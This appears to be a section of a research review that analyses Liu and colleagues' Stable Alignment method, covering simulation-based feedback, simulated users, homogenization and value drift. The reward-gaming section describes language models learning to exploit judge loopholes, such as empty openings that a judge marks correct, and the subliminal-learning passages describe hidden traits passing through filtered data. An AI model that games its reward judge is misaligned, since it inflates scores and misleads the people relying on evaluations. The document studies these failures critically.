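A reliable check lets a mediocre model produce excellent data. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 problems right. A perfect checker keeps those 100 answers and throws out the other 900, so everything that remains is correct. Now replace the checker with a judge that accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. It keeps 90 right answers and 180 wrong ones, and two thirds of the training data is wrong. Liu and colleagues treated it as an open question how far a model can improve by learning from its own data. The arithmetic suggests that the answer depends heavily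 on the judge. (Even running code is an imperfect check, since a program can run smoothly and do the wrong thing.)

Liu had already worked on a simulation with a good outside reference. In *Mind's Eye*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave language models access to MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how objects move. Suppose the question is which of two baseballs will land first if one is heavier. A small language model, trained on 200,000 pairs of questions and code, turns the question into a scene that MuJoCo can run, with "heavier" represented as a mass of 10 against a mass of 1. MuJoCo simulates the fall, another program turns the outcome into a sentence, and that sentence goes into the prompt as a hint. The main language model then answers without extra training.

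The researchers tested this on about 3,900 questions covering motion, friction, free fall, projectiles, collisions and slopes. The results below are the percentages of questions that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, answered correctly.

| Hint in the prompt | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Correct simulation | 51.9 | 84.2 |
| Simulation of the wrong property | 30.4 | 54.3 |
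| Incorrect simulation | 24.6 | 39.6 |

The gain is very large when the simulation is correct and almost disappears when it is incorrect. Liu and colleagues warned that a bad simulator could leave a model worse off than no simulator. The averages don't show such harm, since the incorrect hints left GPT-3 about where it started, but they do show that the benefit came from the hints being true.

GPT-3 scored 84.2 per cent with a hint that came close to giving the answer away, so the score is not a measure of its grasp of physics. MuJoCo also produced the benchmark's answers, and the researchers built the code templates around the benchmark's types of question. Researchers still cite the approach. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) places it among methods that ground a model's reasoning in a simulator, and describes later work that uses simulation in a closed loop.

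Anyone who doubts a MuJoCo simulation can test it by dropping two baseballs, but there is no comparable way to check a simulated moral discussion. In Sandbox, language models both wrote the answers and rated them. People can serve as an outside check, but the method was meant to reduce the need for human judgement.

Cao and colleagues' classification doesn't capture this difference. They group social interactions with external tools as "environment feedback", which they contrast with feedback from a trained model. But in a simulated society like Sandbox, the environment consists of trained models.

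### Simulated people since 2024

Pang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with MATRIX, their 2024 simulator in which one model plays every role. The simulator needs a way to reject impossible events, such as a character acting beyond their abilities. They wrote that an external engine would be impractical because the characters can do so many different things. Instead, the model that plays the characters also judges, using its own common sense, whether each action is feasible, and it writes the critique of any harm that follows. They acknowledged that MATRIX creates no new knowledge and only draws out knowledge of social norms already in the model. Still, in 875 human ratings, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the simulations did better than GPT-4 on alignment with human values. But if the model is wrong about how people would react, nothing inside the simulation will correct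 it.

Researchers have since simulated political bodies as well. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights february 25*, a digest on the forum LessWrong, describes work that found troubling preferences in language models, including unequal valuations of human lives in different countries. As a preliminary remedy, the researchers fine-tuned models to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly. A simulated assembly is faster and cheaper than a real one, but checking whether it votes as real citizens would still requires asking them.

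*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, measured that kind of gap for a more ordinary task. It studied simulated users, which developers increasingly use in place of people to train and test AI agents. The researchers tested one agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on τ-bench, where an agent has to complete tasks by talking to a user and operating software tools. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with real users, and between 82.4 and 84.4 per cent of the time when leading commercial models played the user.

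The agent was the same, so the simulated users had made the job easier. Phan and colleagues attribute this to training that makes assistants helpful and explicit, even when they play customers. Real users can be vague or impatient, and sometimes change their minds halfway through. An error of about 20 points is large, and it occurred on tasks with definite goals. A simulated discussion of ethics could be wrong by as much, and no one would have a success rate to check it against.

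Their solution was to train a simulator on real conversations. They also used people's reports of why they had sent a message and how they felt about the reply, and identified 13 common behaviours from these, such as refusing to clarify a request. Purpose-built simulators came within 10.3 points of the success rate with real users, while every off-the-shelf model was at least 14.9 points away. Agents trained with MIMESIS also did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine simulated users that were not used in training.

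This is close to what Liu and colleagues recommended in 2024, which was to combine simulation with real data and compare it with the real world. Phan and colleagues still save human labour, because one simulator can hold any number of conversations, but they needed a good deal of human data to make those conversations realistic. The nine users in the final comparison were also simulated, so that result is weaker evidence of how the agents would do with people.

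Google also uses synthetic data in its main models, though not necessarily for alignment. Eric Chu, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, lists synthetic data, reinforcement learning and coding among the efforts he has led on Gemini.

### Liu's work since the survey

Liu's more recent publications are on other subjects. The 2025 entries under Liu's name in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, are about turning images of web pages into code, fine-tuning models efficiently, and privacy. The papers on the first two subjects are conference versions of work from 2024. The list ran to May 2025 when last updated and includes some papers by other people of the same name.

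*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (Mckenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which Liu co-authored, studies training under differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one person's data. The noise makes training less stable and more expensive, and the paper's results help developers predict the trade-off. According to Google Research's *VaultGemma*, this work guided the design of VaultGemma, an open one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy. None of these papers addresses alignment data, but a change of research topic doesn't indicate whether Liu still holds the views he set out in 2024.

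## Does generated feedback avoid reward gaming, homogenization and value drift?

Liu and colleagues designed Stable Alignment partly to avoid reward gaming, and they partly conceded two other criticisms, homogenization and value drift. Homogenization is the narrowing of a model's answers or expressed values towards a few common ones. Value drift is a growing gap between the values a model expresses and the ones it should have. Most of the evidence comes from studies of whole classes of methods. None of these studies tested Stable Alignment, so their relevance depends on how closely their set-ups resemble Sandbox.

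### Reward gaming

RLHF allows reward gaming because the model keeps writing new answers, and training reinforces whatever the reward model overrates. In Stable Alignment, Liu and colleagues fixed the ratings before training, so the model can't try new answers and see how the raters respond.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how the loop works. They trained a small language model on maths problems, with a model judge's verdict as the only reward. Beforehand, they estimated how often the model wrote each of 14 kinds of worthless answer, and how often the judge accepted them. They combined the two in a quantity called exposure:

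exposure = N · p · FPR

N is the number of answers the model writes in each training step, which was 256. p is the share of answers with a given flaw, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. If a flaw appears in 2 per cent of answers and the judge accepts 60 per cent of those, the flaw receives about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. A flaw that appears in 0.5 per cent of answers and has an FPR of 90 per cent receives only about 1.2, so training should reinforce it more slowly.

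The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone predicted that flaw in only six. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw by rule in four further runs, the model exploited a different one each time. However, they had planted the flaws through earlier fine-tuning because the model almost never produced them naturally. Three control runs without planted flaws showed no exploitation. The study is good evidence about which flaw a model will exploit first, but not about how common reward gaming is.

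Reward gaming can happen even when researchers don't plant it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the model had learned to write short, empty openings, which a 72-billion-parameter judge model kept marking as correct.

A model trained on a fixed set of rated answers can't game the ratings by writing new answers, because only the answers the agents wrote have ratings. This is an advantage over RLHF and Constitutional AI, which both use a reward model to score new answers during training.

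Some of the pressure to please the raters has only moved to an earlier stage, though. Sandbox agents revise their answers to get better ratings, and the revised answers become training data. The agents' weights don't change, so this is a much weaker search than reinforcement learning, but it is still a search for text that models rate highly. Under the stopping rule, a less aligned answer could even count as progress. The rule multiplies alignment by engagement, so an answer rated 5 for alignment and 6 for engagement (30) scores higher than one rated 7 and 4 (28).

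Stable Alignment can also learn the raters' ordinary mistakes, such as a preference for long answers inherited from ChatGPT's trainers. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found another bias, in which model judges favoured student models trained on data from the judge itself, from a model it was derived from or that was derived from it, or from another model in its family. In the main Sandbox runs, the agents and the observer were all OpenAI models. *Preference Leakage* tested judges of trained students, not raters of training data, but a preference for a family's style could affect both.

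*SOTOPIA-π*, the study in which model judges overrated the trained agents, is the closest to Liu's set-up. Its 7-billion-parameter student learned partly by imitating an expert and partly by reinforcing its own behaviour. It matched a GPT-4-based expert at achieving social goals. Filtering conversations by a model's ratings can therefore both improve an agent and inflate its score.

Removing the reward model doesn't prevent every kind of over-optimization (training past the point where it helps). *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that models trained with methods that have no separate reward model commonly get better and then worse as they move away from the starting model. It lists DPO and RRHF, two of Stable Alignment's rivals, among such methods. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*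 (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in earlier experiments, the decline was larger for methods that use fixed data than for those that sample new answers during training.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to DPO's built-in restraint working only near the starting model. DPO widens the gap between a good answer and a bad one, and it can do so while making both less probable. The lost probability must shift to other answers, which may include unrated ones outside the dataset. Fixed data therefore prevents the model from probing the rater, but it also means that no rater sees the new answers the model becomes more likely to give.

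*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) offers a partial defence. It treats the decline in DPO as overfitting to the training data, not as exploitation of a reward model's errors. In its experiments, DPO beat a standard form of RLHF that had suffered badly from such exploitation.

Stable Alignment's loss has some protection that DPO lacks, because it directly raises the probability of the best answer and stops penalizing a bad one once the gap between the two is wide enough. But it has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point. The harm Liu and colleagues saw from heavier penalties looks like a form of over-optimization, although their milder setting avoided it.

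The best evidence that gaming did not spoil the result comes from human raters, who had no part in the training and still rated Stable Alignment well above the RLHF baseline. Their ratings rule out a collapse in which the model writes rubbish that scores well with a judge, but not subtler errors that the raters shared with the models or failed to notice.

### Homogenization

Sandbox encourages agreement because agents revise their answers towards what their neighbours approve of, then tend to keep the revised view. Training the model to favour the highest-rated answer can narrow the range of views further.

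Suppose that 60 of 100 people would rate answer A at 7 and answer B at 3, while the other 40 would do the reverse. A averages 5.4 and B averages 4.6. If M is 0.5, as in the earlier example, B's loss has to be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 higher per token than A's. The effect multiplies with each token, so if both answers are 20 tokens long, the model becomes about 3,000 times less likely to write B than A, even though 40 of the 100 people prefer B. The model might still express B's view in other words, but the loss does nothing to preserve the 60–40 split.

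A Sandbox society might not have produced such a split, since its agents share one underlying model. Liu and colleagues conceded that simulations built on public models "might predominantly reflect mainstream value judgments". They wrote that developers may need agents trained on data from some minority groups to represent them, but did not test this.

Liu and colleagues published a plot to show that the Sandbox data is more diverse than Alpaca's training data or a standard set of human comparisons. But the plot only measures variety in the instructions, by counting their main verbs and the objects of those verbs. "Defend euthanasia", "explain abortion" and "criticise a strike" would count as three different combinations, even if every answer expressed the same cautiously centrist values. Liu and colleagues also acknowledged that the trained model sometimes gives generic answers, which they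 attributed partly to its small size.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, give some reason to doubt that a society built from several different models would be more varied. They studied more than 70 language models, reporting 25 in detail, and collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions. They converted the answers into numerical representations of their meaning and measured their similarity. The average similarity among one model's answers to a question exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

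Those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar any two answers to the same question tend to be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and found that 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs also exceeded 0.8 in similarity. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. Neither study had a matched set of human answers, so they don't show whether models are more alike than people.

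Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the original paper's best-known example, in which models asked for a metaphor about time seemed to produce just two clusters, rivers and weavers. They instead found one dominant image, the river, and many rare ones. The river still appeared in 604 of their 750 replies, which came from 15 models. The rare images show that the models can already produce alternatives, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Liu could have given his agents more varied prompts too.

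A less famous result from *Artificial Hivemind*, which the reanalysis did not challenge, may be more worrying for Liu's method. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models and model judges matched human ratings less well on answers of similar quality about which people disagreed. If the same is true of Sandbox's observer, its ratings are least reliable on the questions where a mainstream bias would do most harm. This evidence is indirect. A direct test would be to ask the model contested questions before and after Stable Alignment and compare the spread of its answers with the spread in a survey of people.

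Model collapse is a more extreme narrowing that can occur when models learn repeatedly from generated text. Suppose one text in 1,000 expresses a rare view, and a model learns this frequency exactly, then writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the view is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the successor has no example of the view to learn from, and later generations can't easily recover it.

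Collapse is a weak objection to Liu and colleagues' experiment because they kept LLaMA out of the simulation, which avoids the most direct loop, and ran only one round of training. The objection would be stronger if developers used each new model to play the agents that train the next one. Using another company's model is also less of a safeguard if models already resemble one another.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues, including Diyi Yang of the Stable Alignment team, found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that adding synthetic data to the original data, instead of replacing it, can prevent the cycle. In the example above, the rare view would stay in the collection even if every generated text left it out, although its share would shrink as the collection grew. This supports the survey's advice to mix generated data with real data. But mixing preserves only views that the real data already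 contained, so it doesn't help groups missing from that data.

### Value drift

Value drift can happen when training shifts the values a model expresses, or when society's values change while the model's stay the same.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked value shifts by asking Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points in training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral, and two of the researchers agreed with its labels on 92 per cent of a sample of 100.

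Supervised fine-tuning influenced the models' stances most, and it did so quickly. When the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first 9 per cent of training. Training on the Alpaca dataset instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the datasets, as 72.3 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach political views.

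Later training on standard preference data changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style rather than stance. When Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs that took opposite sides, DPO shifted the models considerably, but PPO, the algorithm often used in RLHF, hardly changed them. They attributed PPO's small effect to its penalty for diverging from the starting model.

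This matters for Stable Alignment because it usually started from Alpaca, so some of its stances may come from Alpaca's training data rather than Sandbox. Liu and colleagues found that skipping the Alpaca stage barely changed the alignment rating on ordinary questions (7.30 against 7.35). That is reassuring about refusals and general conduct, but two models with the same rating could still give different answers about immigration. Stable Alignment also lacks PPO's penalty, so Sandbox data with a consistent political leaning could probably shift the model's stances too.

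In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers similarly found that most of the safety-relevant properties they examined in Gemini seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. They cautioned against assuming this holds for other model families. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reported that removing examples with unwanted traits from the fine-tuning data often worked surprisingly poorly. Checking generated conversations for bad content may therefore not be enough to keep such traits out of the model.

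"Subliminal learning", which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, suggests how a trait can survive such filtering. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and have it write lists of numbers. They discard anything that isn't a number and train a "student" model on the rest. The student may then name the owl as its favourite animal. If values can transfer this way, reading the Sandbox transcripts would not reveal everything the agents passed on.

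The effect depends heavily on whether teacher and student share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether skill at counting letters would transfer through ordinary written answers instead of numbers. A student with the teacher's base model improved, but one with a different base model scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control.

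Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that subliminal learning can occur without a shared base model. They trained thousands of small students and counted those whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. With Pythia models, 97 per cent of students met this threshold when teacher and student were the same model, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student had different architectures, 14 per cent met it, with a median rise of 2.5 points.

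Training choices matter too. Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect comes from LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In one of their tests, a student mentioned wolves 50.4 per cent of the time with its usual system prompt and 12.9 per cent without it. Feng, Springer and colleagues corrected part of this account in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). They found that the effect isn't peculiar to LoRA, since other ways of restraining the training also strengthened it, as did more data. LoRA still made a large difference in their tests. With about 25,800 examples, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student.

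In Stable Alignment, OpenAI models played the agents and the students were LLaMA or PaLM 2 models, so this sort of hidden transfer was probably weak. Liu and colleagues kept the trained model out of the simulation to avoid collapse, which also removed the condition under which hidden traits transfer best. A developer that used its own model to play the agents and then trained a copy of that model on the transcripts would lose this protection.

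Openly expressed values are a more likely route. Sandbox transcripts contain many moral judgements in plain English, and the model learns from them directly. Feng and colleagues describe a related effect, phantom transfer, in which a preference passes between model families through ordinary written answers, even after filtering. Later investigation found that the answers still contained faint traces of the preference, which people and models could often detect.

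Changes in society are a separate problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that Sandbox "assumes a static view of human societal norms" and that its values may not match current ones. They suggested giving the agents access to search engines but did not test the idea.

Web access would help with some of this. If a country legalised assisted dying, agents with a search engine could learn about the new law and stop describing the practice as a crime there. But they could not reliably learn from a search how many people approve of it, since the people who write about a subject online are not a representative sample. Searching also can't settle whether a model should adopt a new norm. If public hostility towards a minority surged, few developers would want their model to adopt that attitude.

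Other parts of Sandbox would hinder the update. Each agent's memory makes it more likely to repeat its earlier views, so developers would have to clear or date the old entries. The observer would also need current information, or it might give low ratings to answers that reflect the new norm. The trained model learns from a finished set of transcripts, so it would not change until someone reran the simulation and the training.

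Repeating the process is fairly easy, and Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning can change a model's stances quickly. Finding out what people now believe is harder, and developers would still have to ask them.
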